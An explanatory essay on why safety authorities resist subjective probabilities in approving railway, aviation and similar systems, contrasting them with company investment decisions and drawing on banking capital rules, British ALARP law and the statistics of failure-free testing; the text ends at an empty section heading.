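# Economic and safety risk assessment: why subjective probabilities are hard to accept in safety approval

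## What separates an economic risk decision from a safety approval?

Risk assessment means finding out what can go wrong with a system or plan, how likely each mishap is and how much harm it would do. A company does this when it decides what to build, insure or protect, and it can act on the result at once. The maker of a railway signalling system, an airliner or a reactor also assesses risk, but is not allowed to put the system into use until a safety authority has accepted it. The authority is a public body or an assessor that such a body recognises. The company that requests approval and supplies the evidence is called the applicant.

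In *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation* (2017), the railway engineer Jens Braband contrasts economic and safety assessments. An economic assessment is used to find the solution most likely to turn out best when much is unknown. A safety assessment concerns people's lives and health, and a safety authority must ultimately accept it. For that reason, Braband writes, "it is hard to deal with subjective probabilities in the approval process". A subjective probability, also called a degree of belief, is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how strongly a person believes something, given what they know.

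Braband makes the remark in passing while objecting to methods that score the likelihood of an attack, in a paper about protecting railway signalling from hackers. The paper gives no example of an authority rejecting such a number. Braband worked for Siemens, which supplies signalling, so the remark reflects an applicant's perspective. It is best read as a practitioner's account of where approvals stall.

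A company can make an economic risk decision using rough, subjective probabilities. Suppose a train operator can pay €200,000 a year for a backup that would prevent an outage of its ticketing servers, which would cost €5 million in lost sales. The backup pays for itself if the chance of an outage in a given year is above 4 per cent (200,000 divided by 5 million). The servers are new and have no outage records, but the head of IT puts the chance at about 10 per cent, a colleague says 6 and another says 15. All three estimates are above 4 per cent, so the operator buys the backup, without needing anyone's permission. If one of them had said 2 per cent, the managers would have discussed the disagreement and still made the decision themselves.

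If the same operator wants new signalling on one of its lines, the hard number to estimate is the chance that the system will clear a train into a section of track that another train occupies. In this case, someone outside the company has to accept the estimate.

### What the word "probability" can mean

The 10 per cent in the ticketing example is a belief. Other probabilities describe how often something happens, whatever anyone believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives an example of each. A person who says it will probably rain in Canberra this week is expressing a degree of confidence. Someone with a better forecast may be more or less confident, and neither has necessarily made a mistake. The probability that a radium atom decays within a year, roughly 0.0004, is a fact about the physical world. In a large collection of these atoms,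 about four in every ten thousand will decay in that time.

The radium figure is easiest to understand as a frequency probability, which is the share of cases in which an event happens over a long run of similar cases. SIUE's *A quick intro to the main interpretations of probability* makes explicit that a frequency always needs a class of cases to count in. For a die, the class is obviously all the throws, but for a relay in a signal box an engineer has to choose the class, which might be all relays of that make or only those used in a damp climate.

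The encyclopedia also describes a third concept of probability, the degree to which a body of evidence supports a claim, such as how strongly seismological data support a forecast of an earthquake in California. The boundaries between the concepts are loose, since a sensible person's degree of belief should follow the evidence and match the known frequency where there is one.

A probability based on observed frequencies looks the same on paper as one based on expert judgment. Both normally follow the standard rules: no probability is below 0, a certain event has probability 1, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add. An analyst can use these rules to combine probabilities, but they are almost no help in finding the initial values. A failure probability of 0.001 in a risk report could come from a count over ten thousand tests or from an engineer's opinion, and readers can't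 tell which unless the writer explains. In Reniers and Aven (2013), *How to define and interpret a probability in a risk and safety setting*, Terje Aven complained that few papers in the risk and safety fields explain what their probabilities mean. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* (2005), thought it essential to distinguish experts' estimates clearly from observed frequencies, partly because people tend to be too confident in their own estimates.

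### Chance in the world and gaps in knowledge

Engineers also distinguish variation in the world from ignorance about the world. The computer scientist John Rushby illustrates the distinction with a coin in *Explaining Software Certification*. Suppose Rushby knows the coin's exact probability of heads. He still can't predict how many heads will come up in 100 tosses, because the tosses themselves vary. This is chance variation, or aleatory uncertainty, and no amount of study removes it. If he hands the coin to a stranger, she faces the same variation but also doesn't know the probability of heads. This lack of knowledge is epistemic uncertainty, and she can reduce it by tossing the coin, finding out how the mint made it or looking up the record of similar coins.

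A fair coin tossed 100 times gives between 40 and 60 heads about 95% of the time. Someone who first tosses the coin 10,000 times will know its probability of heads to within about one percentage point, but the number of heads in her next 100 tosses will vary just as widely as before.

In Rushby's view, chance variation calls for reading a probability as a frequency, while lack of knowledge allows reading it as either a frequency or a belief. A safety claim often contains both kinds of uncertainty. For example, an engineer might give a valve's failure rate as once in a thousand demands, then describe her own knowledge of the valve by adding that she is 90 per cent sure the true rate is no worse.

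Decision theorists use two terms that can mislead. They call a decision "under risk" when the probabilities are known and "under uncertainty" when they are not. Hansson illustrated the first with a gambler at a roulette table and the second with an explorer entering an unexplored jungle. The explorer knows about the tigers and snakes but can only guess at the chance of an attack, and may also meet dangerous species that no one has described. Hansson argued that decisions about new technology are far more like the explorer's than the gambler's, and that risk analysts too often treat them as if the probabilities were known.

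### The steps of an approval

Approval, which some industries call certification or licensing, differs in its details from one industry to another. Railways are a good example because their rules are public and fairly short. The steps below follow the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013). *Authorisation to Place in Service*, from Ireland's rail safety authority, the CRR, still lists this regulation among the main legal requirements.

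The applicant first decides whether its change to the railway is significant. It considers the worst credible result of a failure, how new and complex the change is, and whether staff can monitor the change afterwards and undo it. The regulation leaves this decision to expert judgement. If the change is not significant, the applicant files its reasons and the full procedure does not apply.

If the change is significant, the applicant describes the system and its surroundings, and a competent team enters every reasonably foreseeable hazard (a condition that could lead to an accident) in a hazard record. The team may set a hazard aside when the risk is so small that no further measure would be reasonable, but the hazard stays in the record with the reason, so that an outsider can check it.

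The two decisions also differ in the source of the acceptance criterion, the level of risk or the rule that the system must meet. An applicant for safety approval can follow a recognised code of practice, compare the system with a similar one that has proved acceptable in use, or estimate the risk explicitly. The applicant chooses among these routes, and the assessor may not impose one. If the applicant estimates the risk, it must compare the result with criteria from European law or national rules, whereas the 4 per cent threshold in the ticketing example came from the operator's own costs. According to *Risk acceptance*, guidance on robots and autonomous systems from the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, some regulators have very clear criteria, while elsewhere the applicant may have to argue case by case that the remaining risk is acceptable.

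The applicant then designs the safety measures, shows that the system meets the resulting requirements and documents the work in a safety case. A safety case is the argument and evidence that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Under the railway rules, it must include the names and roles of the experts who did the assessment, the results of each phase, the evidence of compliance and all the applicant's assumptions.

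An independent assessor reviews both the process and its results and writes a report listing any breaches of the rules. The applicant usually appoints the assessor, who must be accredited or officially recognized. The applicant may disagree with parts of the report if it justifies the disagreement in writing. It then signs a declaration that it has all identified hazards and their associated risks under acceptable control.

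The last step is approval by the safety authority. In Britain, according to the Department for Transport, this comes after the project compiles a technical file and a third-party body assesses it. The British rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, says in *Investing in the rail network* that it checks whether the applicant has carried out the process correctly and, if so, authorises the system on the basis of the file. The European rules go further and bar a national authority from asking for extra checks or risk analyses unless it can demonstrate a substantial safety risk. The parties may still talk well before the decision, as in Northern Ireland, where the Department for Infrastructure's *Approach to Authorisation for the Placing in Service of Subsystems* (2026) provides for contact before the application and for reviews at set stages of a project.

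Braband's phrase about acceptance by an authority covers the work of both the assessor and the authority. On the railway, the authority does not usually recalculate the risk. The assessor reads the argument first and most closely, and an applicant who relies on a subjective probability has to convince the assessor to accept it before the authority sees the file.

These approvals are routine. In October 2026, Bahnblogstelle's *Alstom erhält Zulassung für digitales Zugsicherungssystem in Großbritannien* reported the approval of a Class 180 train fitted with the European Train Control System, a digital signalling and train protection system, for the British operator Grand Central. Network Rail's *Grand Central fleet approval brings digitally-signalled high speed services closer* described the approval as a step towards the country's first digitally signalled high-speed services.

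### Who bears the loss

If the head of IT is wrong about the ticketing servers, the loss falls on the operator, which made the estimate and would have kept the savings. If an applicant is wrong about a signalling system, the first people harmed are passengers, train crew and track workers, who did not make the estimate and do not profit from the sale. Most of them never saw the estimate.

Hansson treats this as a reason why the size of a risk can't by itself settle whether the risk is acceptable. He observes that most people think it matters whether someone hoping to make a fortune endangers himself or others, even if the probability and the harm are identical. He has a similar doubt about averages. One chance in 1,000 of killing 1,000 people and one chance in 10 of killing 10 people both come to one expected death, but there are moral reasons for regarding one as worse. In the ticketing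 example, the operator needed only the average amount of money lost.

In both kinds of decision, losses can fall on the party taking the risk and on others. An applicant whose system kills people may well face claims for damages, and the European regulation expressly preserves civil liability alongside the applicant's responsibility for the risk assessment. Business failures also hurt outsiders, such as employees and creditors. If an authority wrongly refuses a safe system, the applicant loses its investment, and passengers remain exposed to a higher risk if the new system would have been safer than the old one. However, the applicant cannot make up for a death the way it can repay a financial loss.

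### How small the numbers are

Aviation provides a typical safety target. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes one accepted way to show that an airliner's systems are safe. A catastrophic failure condition is one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Its average probability should be on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. This means the FAA expects no such failure during the whole operational life of all aircraft of that type.

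A single aircraft flying nonstop would take about 114,000 years to reach a billion hours. By Rushby's count, the entire Airbus A320 family had flown about 100 million hours, a tenth of that. An aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year and just meets the target has about a three-in-a-million chance each year of suffering any one such failure. The break-even chance in the ticketing example was more than 10,000 times as large.

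The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British aviation authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That left one per ten million flight hours for all system failures together. So that applicants would not have to add up every hazard, the authority then assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, or one per billion flight hours. The FAA has kept this value because aircraft designed under the guidance have had an acceptable safety record in service, though it does not treat the number alone as proof of safety.

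European railway rules also set a target failure probability of one in a billion per operating hour for electronic functions whose failure could lead directly to a disaster with many deaths. For the system that shuts down a nuclear reactor, Rushby cites a target of less than one in a thousand for the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the system fails the next time it has to act.

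Nobody treats such figures as exact. The FAA may accept a result within a factor of three of one in a billion as "on the order of" that figure, and it sometimes accepts a larger difference. In a German talk on a draft railway standard, Braband said experts do not dispute that a quantitative risk analysis gets the order of magnitude right at best.

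## Why does a number that satisfies a company fail to satisfy an authority?

A well-developed theory justifies a company in acting on a subjective probability. In the mid-twentieth century, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti and the American statistician Leonard Savage worked out how someone can choose sensibly using beliefs alone, without frequency data.

De Finetti defined probability in terms of betting. Flage, Aven and colleagues, in *Concerns, challenges and directions of development for the issue of representing uncertainty* (2014), give the definition in the form that risk analysts use. A ticket pays €1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. A person's probability for the event is the price she would pay for this ticket, provided she would also pay €1 minus that price for a ticket that pays €1 if the event does not happen. At a probability of 0.3, she would pay 30 cents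 for the first ticket and 70 cents for the second. Someone who dislikes gambling can compare the event with a draw from an urn instead. Her probability is 0.3 if she is as unsure about the event as about drawing a red ball when 30 of the 100 balls are red.

The bets show why beliefs should obey the rules of probability. Suppose someone pays 30 cents for the first ticket and 80 cents for the opposite one. She has spent €1.10 on a pair that always pays €1, so she loses 10 cents whatever happens. Prices that add up to €1 prevent this loss, but she can still be wrong about the event. Someone who prices the tickets at 30 and 70 cents is as consistent as someone who prices them at 60 and 40, and the theory doesn't determine which of them is closer to the truth.

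Savage extended the idea from bets to choices in general. He proved that anyone whose preferences meet a short list of consistency conditions chooses as if she gave each possible outcome a probability and a utility, a number for how much she wants it, and picked the option with the highest expected utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. If a company can easily afford to lose the amount at stake, money is a good enough substitute for utility.

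### An investment

Suppose a company can spend €10 million on a new product that will bring in €40 million if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. A manager believes the chance of success is 0.3. The expected income is 0.3 × 40 = €12 million, so the expected gain is €2 million. The company breaks even at a probability of 0.25, because a quarter of 40 is 10.

A colleague who puts the probability at 0.28 expects a gain of €1.2 million, and another who puts it at 0.35 expects €4 million. Both would make the investment, so their disagreement matters no more than the one over the ticketing servers did.

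The threshold also depends on the company. Economists often model caution by using the logarithm of total wealth as the utility, so that losing a million hurts a poor firm more than a rich one. The threshold is then about 0.26 for a company worth €500 million and about 0.32 for one worth €50 million. The manager whose probability is 0.28 would vote against the product in the smaller company. The company doesn't need outsiders to agree with it about how cautious it should be.

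If products like this really succeed one time in five, the company loses €2 million on average per launch. It bears that loss itself and can learn from it. A company that launches ten such products a year and estimates their chance of success at 0.3 expects 15 successes in five years. If it sees only about 10, its managers have a reason to lower their estimates.

### A signalling system

Suppose a safety authority will accept a signalling system only if it fails dangerously no more than once in ten million hours of operation, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. The applicant's engineers believe the rate is 0.5 failures per ten million hours. The independent assessor reads the same documents and believes it is 50. Each belief can be consistent in de Finetti's sense, but the engineers' figure is below the limit and the assessor's is above it, so the engineers would approve the system and the assessor would refuse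 it.

The obvious remedy is to collect evidence. Suppose the system runs for 100,000 hours without a dangerous failure, which takes more than 11 years on one installation or about 14 months on ten. Bayes' rule prescribes how far each party should move. A person's probabilities before taking the evidence into account are the prior, and those afterwards are the posterior. For two rival claims the rule is:

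posterior odds = prior odds × (probability of the evidence under one claim ÷ its probability under the other)

If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt). This is e^(−0.005), or 0.995, on the applicant's figure and e^(−0.5), or 0.607, on the assessor's. The evidence therefore shifts the odds towards the applicant by a factor of 0.995 ÷ 0.607, or about 1.6.

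That is very little. An assessor who considered only the two figures and began 90 per cent sure of the higher one is still about 85 per cent sure of it. A newcomer who began with even odds would now give the applicant's figure a probability of 62 per cent. This would not justify approval either, because the higher figure still has a probability of 38 per cent, and it is high enough to bring the newcomer's average estimate to about 19 failures per ten million hours.

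To bring that average within the limit, the newcomer would have to be about 99 per cent sure that the applicant is right. Starting from even odds, the newcomer would need roughly 930,000 failure-free hours to become that sure, or 106 years on a single installation. Smaller disagreements take longer to resolve. If the two estimates were 0.5 and 2 failures per ten million hours, which are still on opposite sides of the limit, shifting the odds by a factor of 100 would take about 31 million failure-free hours.

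*Quantifying Risk and How It All Goes Wrong* (Miller, 2018) describes a study in which the Danish institute Risø gave six consultancies identical information about one chemical installation. For three of the installation's eleven systems, their risk estimates differed by a factor of more than 10,000. After the consultancies aligned their assumptions as far as they could, the estimates still differed by a factor of about 100, and in one case by 10,000.

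Different subjective probabilities can cause disagreement in a company as well as in a safety approval. Two managers who believed 0.2 and 0.3 would disagree about the investment, but their chief executive could side with either of them, and the company would bear the consequences. An authority can also pick a side, but others can challenge its choice. If it follows the assessor, the applicant will ask why the assessor's belief should count for more than its own, and if it follows the applicant, passengers can ask why the applicant's belief should count for more than the assessor's.

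### When the person who judges does not decide

Some statisticians, including Dennis Lindley, have argued that probability is all anyone needs to express uncertainty. In their view, people may struggle to put a number on their beliefs, but that is a reason to improve how they are questioned, not a flaw in the concept of probability. Flage and colleagues consider this too strong as a general claim, and their objection depends on who uses the number.

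Flage and colleagues accept that a subjective probability can be enough when the person who assesses the risk also makes the decision, because the resulting choice is consistent with her own beliefs and preferences. In practice, though, an expert group usually makes the assessment at someone else's request. The results are meant to be independent of the person who asked. Other interested parties also read them, and the decision maker then applies values and preferences that the experts may not share. Flage and colleagues give the example of politicians who use an expert risk assessment to choose between protective measures for society.

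This separation is wider in safety approval. The applicant's engineer forms a belief, her managers put it in the safety case, the assessor reviews it, and the authority accepts or refuses the system. Under Savage's theory, each of them should act on their own probabilities, but none of the others is obliged to adopt the engineer's.

The authority could form its own belief and treat the applicant's subjective probability as one piece of evidence. If past applicants have typically underestimated failure rates tenfold, the authority could multiply the new figure by ten. Separation therefore doesn't make subjective probabilities useless. However, the authority would then have to defend its own belief, including the factor of ten, to an applicant who has lost the approval because of it.

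A company's board of directors also relies on other people's beliefs, because it rarely makes its own forecasts. But the board can choose its forecasters, reward them for accuracy and replace them, and board and forecasters work for the same owners. An authority has no such control over the applicant's engineers. Flage and colleagues add that the issue of relying on others' beliefs arises with any way of expressing uncertainty, so an applicant can't avoid it by replacing the single number with, say, an interval.

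### Equal numbers on unequal knowledge

The same authors write a subjective probability as P(A|K), where A is the event and K is the background knowledge the probability is based on. K covers data, models, assumptions and the degree of agreement among experts. The notation shows that two probabilities can be equal even when the knowledge behind them is very different.

For example, an engineer might put the failure rate of a relay at 0.5 per ten million hours because 20 relays have failed in 400 million hours of service. Another engineer might give the same figure for a new electronic controller because it seems to her about as reliable as the relay. If each device then fails once in its next ten million hours, the estimate for the relay rises only from 0.50 to 0.51, but the second engineer would have little reason to keep her figure for the controller.

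Flage and colleagues illustrate the point with a coin. Most people would give an ordinary-looking coin a probability of 0.5 for heads. Someone who knows nothing about a yes-or-no process may also say 0.5. Lindley suggested writing the two as 100/200 and 1/2, so that the size of the numbers reflects the confidence behind them. One more success changes the first to 101/201, still almost exactly 0.5, and the second to 2/3.

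The source of a probability matters less to a company with one decision to make. A 0.3 chance of a €40 million return is worth €12 million whether the 0.3 comes from a hundred earlier products or from a hunch. If the company's knowledge is weak, it has a reason to buy more information, but if there isn't time, it can calculate with the number it has. An authority has to consider whether it could defend the number to people who don't share the hunch, and they will question the knowledge behind it, K.

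For this reason, Flage and colleagues want the decision maker to receive the background knowledge together with the probability. They describe a simple way to grade that knowledge as weak, medium or strong. It is weak if the assumptions are strong simplifications, reliable data are missing, experts disagree, or the phenomena are poorly understood. It is strong only if the assumptions are very reasonable, reliable data are plentiful, experts broadly agree, and the models are known to predict well. Anything in between is medium.

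The analyst also checks how much the result depends on each assumption. In one example, the analysis of a process plant assumes that escaping gas ignites at once. The analyst calculates the expected number of deaths on that assumption and again for ignition after 30 seconds. If the second figure is much higher, the assumption needs attention, especially if little is known about ignition at the plant.

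With such a grading, an assessor could accept the relay's figure and ask for more evidence on the controller. It turns a dispute over one number into several narrower questions, some of which have checkable answers, though someone still has to judge when an assumption is "very reasonable" or when agreement is broad. Flage and colleagues say a purely subjective figure may still serve well where the reader wants a particular analyst's view and knows that the figure expresses it.

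### What the applicant stands to gain

The betting definition works because the person who names the price also has to pay it. But if a company applying for approval has engineers who believe the failure rate is twice the limit and report it as nine tenths of the limit, the company wins an order while passengers bear most of the added risk.

Economists call this moral hazard. Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2020), in *Safety-Critical Protective Systems and Margins of Safety*, define it as one party deciding how much risk to take while another bears the loss if things go badly. They argue that liability after an accident doesn't remove the problem, because a profit-maximising company has no economic reason to protect others once further protection stops adding to its profit. The law sometimes also caps what the company would pay. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act limited the liability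 of nuclear operators to $560 million between 1959 and 1982, and Congress later raised the limit to $7 billion. Wortman and colleagues see regulation as a way to protect neighbours in advance, since they might be harmed and have no claim on the profits. Their argument is economic, and they give no data on whether applicants do bias their estimates in their own favour.

In theory, an authority could make the applicant bet on its own figure by having it insure the system for €10 million against a dangerous failure in the next year. A fair premium would be about €4,400 at the applicant's figure of 0.5 failures per ten million hours, and about €430,000 at the assessor's figure of 50. An applicant who refused to sell the cover for €10,000 would show that it doesn't believe its own figure. But an overconfident applicant would sell, and even if the assessor were right, it would pay out nothing in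 about 96 years out of 100.

Incentives distort other evidence as well. An applicant can count failures in a favorable selection of old systems, or leave an unfavorable test out of the file. But an assessor can at least ask for the raw records and count again. The assessor has no comparable way to check whether an engineer believes the probability is 0.5, so a conflict of interest does more damage to a reported belief than to a reported count.

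### Equal treatment and reasons that others can check

An authority handles many applications. If it accepted each applicant's sincere belief, two companies with identical systems could get different decisions because one employs more confident engineers. In the Risø study, according to Miller, risk estimates for one system ranged from intolerable to broadly acceptable by the usual British limits. That system could have passed or failed depending on which consultancy its owner hired.

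Letting each applicant supply its own belief leads to unequal treatment, but an authority could avoid this without requiring a frequency. It could appoint one panel to judge every application, or fix a value that everyone must use. The panel might be wrong about every application, but it would treat them all alike.

The authority and the applicant may both have to explain their decisions later. Miller notes that after a major accident in Britain, the company will almost certainly go to court, where the safety case could be a key part of its defence. Miller thinks predictions may be acceptable in business, investment and project planning, but that a higher standard is needed in a legal setting. Braband draws a similar contrast, although Miller is a practitioner in a different industry and country.

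For example, Miller reports that risk models for process plants typically assume, without explanation, that fire-fighting systems are 50 per cent effective. Miller suspects that the figure is just the midpoint between 0 and 100. An opponent in court could challenge it simply by asking where it came from.

Review can also fail. Miller recalls the English trial of Sally Clark, who was convicted of murdering her two children after an expert witness put the chance of two cot deaths in such a family at 1 in 73 million. The expert had multiplied the chances as if the deaths were independent, although siblings may share a hereditary cause. The court also needed a different probability, that of innocence given that two children had died. The appeal judges called the figure "a straight mathematical calculation", and Clark spent three years in prison before the defence got the conviction overturned.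 Basing a number on population data, as the expert did, therefore doesn't guarantee that reviewers will examine its assumptions. Still, outsiders eventually found the error because they could reconstruct the expert's calculation, which they could not have done with a bare degree of belief.

An authority exists and sets strict limits because passengers bear a risk they didn't choose. That alone doesn't explain why it rejects subjective probabilities, since passengers don't choose a precisely known failure rate either. Lack of consent counts against subjective probabilities in particular only because people who bear a risk without choosing it can fairly ask for a justification that doesn't rest on trusting the company that profits from it.

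### The same trouble in banking

We can test whether the difficulty arises because lives are at stake by looking at banking supervision, where an authority has to approve a number about money. A bank must hold capital, which is money from its owners that can absorb losses, and riskier banks need more of it. Part of the requirement covers operational risk, which includes losses from fraud, human error and computer breakdowns. Large losses of this kind are rare.

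In 2006 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, introduced the Advanced Measurement Approach, an option that let a bank estimate its operational risk with its own model. The bank needed its regulator's approval to do this, according to JD Supra. Capital is expensive, so a bank saved money if its model showed a lower risk, which put it in a position similar to the signalling company's.

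The results disappointed the Basel Committee. Its *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) attributed this to the models' complexity and the wide range of modelling practices, which made banks hard to compare and had eroded confidence in their reported capital ratios. The paper proposed abolishing the option to use such models, and the committee adopted the change in December 2017 as part of a larger reform. *Basel III* (2017) aims to restore credibility, partly by constraining internal models, and notes that many people had lost faith in banks' reported ratios at the height of the financial crisis.

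A formula now replaces each bank's own estimate of its future losses. According to the BIS's *Operational risk standardised approach* (2019), supervisors multiply a measure of the bank's income over three years by fixed coefficients, which rise with the bank's size. They then scale the result according to the bank's record of losses, measured as 15 times its average annual loss over the past ten years. For a bank that has lost an average of €20 million a year, this figure is €300 million.

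The new rules had taken effect in around 80 per cent of the Basel Committee's 27 member jurisdictions by the end of September 2025 (Basel Committee, 2025). The United States is late, and its banking agencies proposed in March 2026 to remove the advanced approaches and set capital for operational risk by a bank's volume of business (OCC, *Regulatory Capital*, 2026). Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, told Congress on 1 December 2026 that she expected a final vote that month (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026).

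The parallel is imperfect. The committee complained about complexity and lack of comparability, not about subjective probabilities in particular. The models combined recorded losses with judgement, so judgement alone can't explain their failure. Supervisors had also approved such models for years, so an accountable body can tolerate them for a time. Still, the problem closely resembles Braband's, even though no lives were at stake.

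The formula still depends on judgement, because someone had to choose the coefficients and the factor of 15. Two banks with the same income and loss record can also face different risks. Travis Hill, who chairs the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, doubted that regulators can measure operational risk accurately with a complex standard formula, according to National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*. The advantage is that the regulator makes the judgement once, in public, and applies it to every bank.

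The American proposal treats market risk, the risk of losses on traded assets, differently. The OCC describes a revised approach based on models, with a standard method as a fallback. A trading desk makes or loses money every working day, so a supervisor can compare a model's predictions with about 250 results a year. A model of rare operational losses could be in use for decades without a comparable test.

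### Weighing costs in British safety law

British safety law challenges Braband's contrast from the opposite direction, because it brings economic reasoning into the approval of systems that can kill. Companies must reduce risks to a level that is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). According to Miller, this means a company should take a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. As a result, safety cases commonly include cost-benefit analysis, which needs probabilities.

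Suppose an accident at a plant would kill ten people, and an analyst puts its chance at 1 in 1,000 a year. A new barrier would cost £1 million and halve that chance over the plant's remaining 20 years, preventing an average of 0.0005 × 20 × 10 = 0.1 deaths. If the analysis values each prevented death at £2 million, the benefit is £200,000. The barrier costs five times that, so if the authority regards any cost above three times the benefit as grossly disproportionate, the company may leave the barrier out.

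A second analyst believes that the accident is ten times as likely. The benefit is now £2 million, twice the cost, and the company must install the barrier. The calculation has the same form as the investment example, but this time the company and the authority both have to accept the result. (The factor of three and the value of a prevented death are assumptions for the example. Miller notes that no precise definition exists of what ALARP requires.)

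American negligence law has a related test, the Hand rule, which Wortman and colleagues write as b < PL. A company is negligent if the burden b of a precaution is smaller than the probability P of the loss multiplied by its size L. If the barrier cost £500,000, the company would not be negligent on the first analyst's figures, because the expected loss is only £200,000. Under ALARP with the assumed factor of three, it would have to install the barrier.

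Miller shows that errors may not cancel when analysts compare two options, though analysts sometimes defend these calculations by saying that they do. If one option carries a risk of 5, give or take 1, and another a risk of 4, give or take 1, the difference can be anything from −1 to 3, so the analyst may not know which option is safer. If both figures are too high by the same factor, the ranking is still correct, but the difference is also too high by that factor, and a cost-benefit test depends on the size of the difference.

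ALARP doesn't require a company to calculate risk. Miller reviewed the main British safety laws, including those for nuclear sites and railways, and found no requirement to quantify risks. The 1992 offshore regulations contained one, but a 2005 revision removed it. Miller has obtained approval for offshore and chemical safety cases without quantifying risk, using reasoned arguments about hazards and the barriers against them.

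But Miller's experience doesn't quite fit Braband's remark. When Miller gave up risk quantification after ten years, the regulator was among those who demanded a justification. Miller suspects that complex risk models are popular because they help both sides agree, since nobody can expect the officials or managers involved to understand every detail. If so, authorities can accept judged probabilities quite readily when the judgements are hidden in a model, but are harder on an applicant who openly labels a number as a belief. Miller is a committed critic of these methods and doesn't count accepted and rejected cases, so this is informed opinion about one country's practice.

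### Money and lives, or private and accountable?

The distinction between private and accountable decisions fits the banking and British examples better than the one between money and lives. Banks ran into the difficulty over money, and British companies weigh money in decisions about lives. A climber who thinks she has a 1 per cent chance of dying on a mountain may climb it without having to prove that figure to any authority. Her life is at stake, but she both judges the risk and takes it.

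Company directors fall somewhere in between. They answer to shareholders for other people's money. American courts, however, generally presume that directors made a business decision honestly and on an informed basis. A shareholder who sues over a failed product has to rebut that presumption, and the directors do not have to prove that 0.3 was the right probability. An applicant for safety approval must persuade the authority to accept the number itself, or an argument that replaces it, before the system runs.

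Accountability doesn't fully explain the difference, since supervisors still work with banks' models of market risk. Market outcomes test a bank's judgement so often that a supervisor needn't take it on trust. A subjective probability becomes hard to defend when someone who doesn't share the belief has to accept it and evidence accumulates too slowly to show who is right.

Danger to life matters mainly through the second condition, because it makes the acceptable failure rate so low that relevant experience is scarce. If the limit and both estimates in the signalling example were a thousand times higher, the newcomer could reach 99 per cent confidence after 39 days of running without a dangerous failure, instead of 106 years. But no authority would set such a high limit for a system whose failure can put two trains on the same track.

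## Can a safety figure be had without judgement?

An applicant who doesn't want to argue about beliefs can run the system and count its failures, which gives both sides the same figure to look at. But a system safe enough to approve should almost never fail dangerously, so the count will usually be zero, and the applicant then has to work out how safe the system is from a test with no failures.

### What a failure-free run shows

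Suppose a system fails at a constant but unknown rate λ. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn), which is 5 per cent when λn is about 3. A system with a failure rate above 3/n therefore has less than one chance in 20 of passing an n-hour test without failing. Statisticians call 3/n the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. The 99 per cent bound is 4.6/n. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same multiples, and the rule applies equally to signalling, flight software and road tests of automated cars.

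The signalling system had run for 100,000 hours without a dangerous failure. The upper bound on its dangerous failure rate is therefore 3 per 100,000 hours, which is 300 times the authority's limit of one per ten million hours. The table shows how long a system must run without a dangerous failure to bring the bound down to various limits.

| Limit on the failure rate | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one installation | Time with 1,000 installations |
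| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 13 days |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

One failure during the run raises the bound from 3/n to 4.7/n, so meeting the aviation target would take 4.7 billion hours instead of 3 billion. In practice the developer will also repair the fault, which changes the system. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) warn that a bad repair can make a program worse by any amount. To rule that out by testing, the developer has to run the repaired program for a long time without failure.

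The "95 per cent" describes how often the test catches a bad system. Ladkin and Littlewood describe it as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the claim about the software is true, and most people would also read it that way, but the calculation alone doesn't support that reading. Suppose an assessor tests 1,000 different systems for n hours each. Ten practically never fail, and the other 990 fail at a rate of exactly 3/n. All ten good systems pass, but so do about 50 of the bad ones, so a system that has passed has only about a one-in-six chance of being good. To work out the probability that a particular system is good, the assessor needs a prior, which here means some idea of how common good systems were before testing.

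### Butler and Finelli's 114,000 years

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test flight software. People often quote their figure of 114,000 years as the time needed to demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion per hour. A single system would also take that long to run for a billion hours, but Butler and Finelli calculated their figure differently.

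Their target was a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, or one in ten billion per hour. They assumed ten copies were tested at once and calculated the average wait for the first failure if the software exactly met the target. The wait is ten billion hours shared among ten copies, or one billion hours (about 114,000 years) each. For the same target and number of copies, the failure-free rule gives about 342,000 years. For the usual aviation target of one in a billion per hour, it gives about 34,000 years.

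Butler and Finelli also showed that stopping at the first failure is a poor test. If the tester sets the pass mark so that good software fails the test only 5 per cent of the time, software ten times worse than the target passes about 60 per cent of the time. Waiting for three failures cuts that pass rate to about 1 per cent but triples the expected duration. With 10,000 copies running, the test would take 342 years.

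Fixing bugs during testing doesn't help much. Butler and Finelli took data from an experiment in which a program's failure rate fell with each repair, and assumed that the trend would continue. The developers would then have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini found the same pattern in tests of a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. The bugs that cause frequent failures turn up first, so the remaining ones take longer to find. In some large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

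### Where testing can be enough

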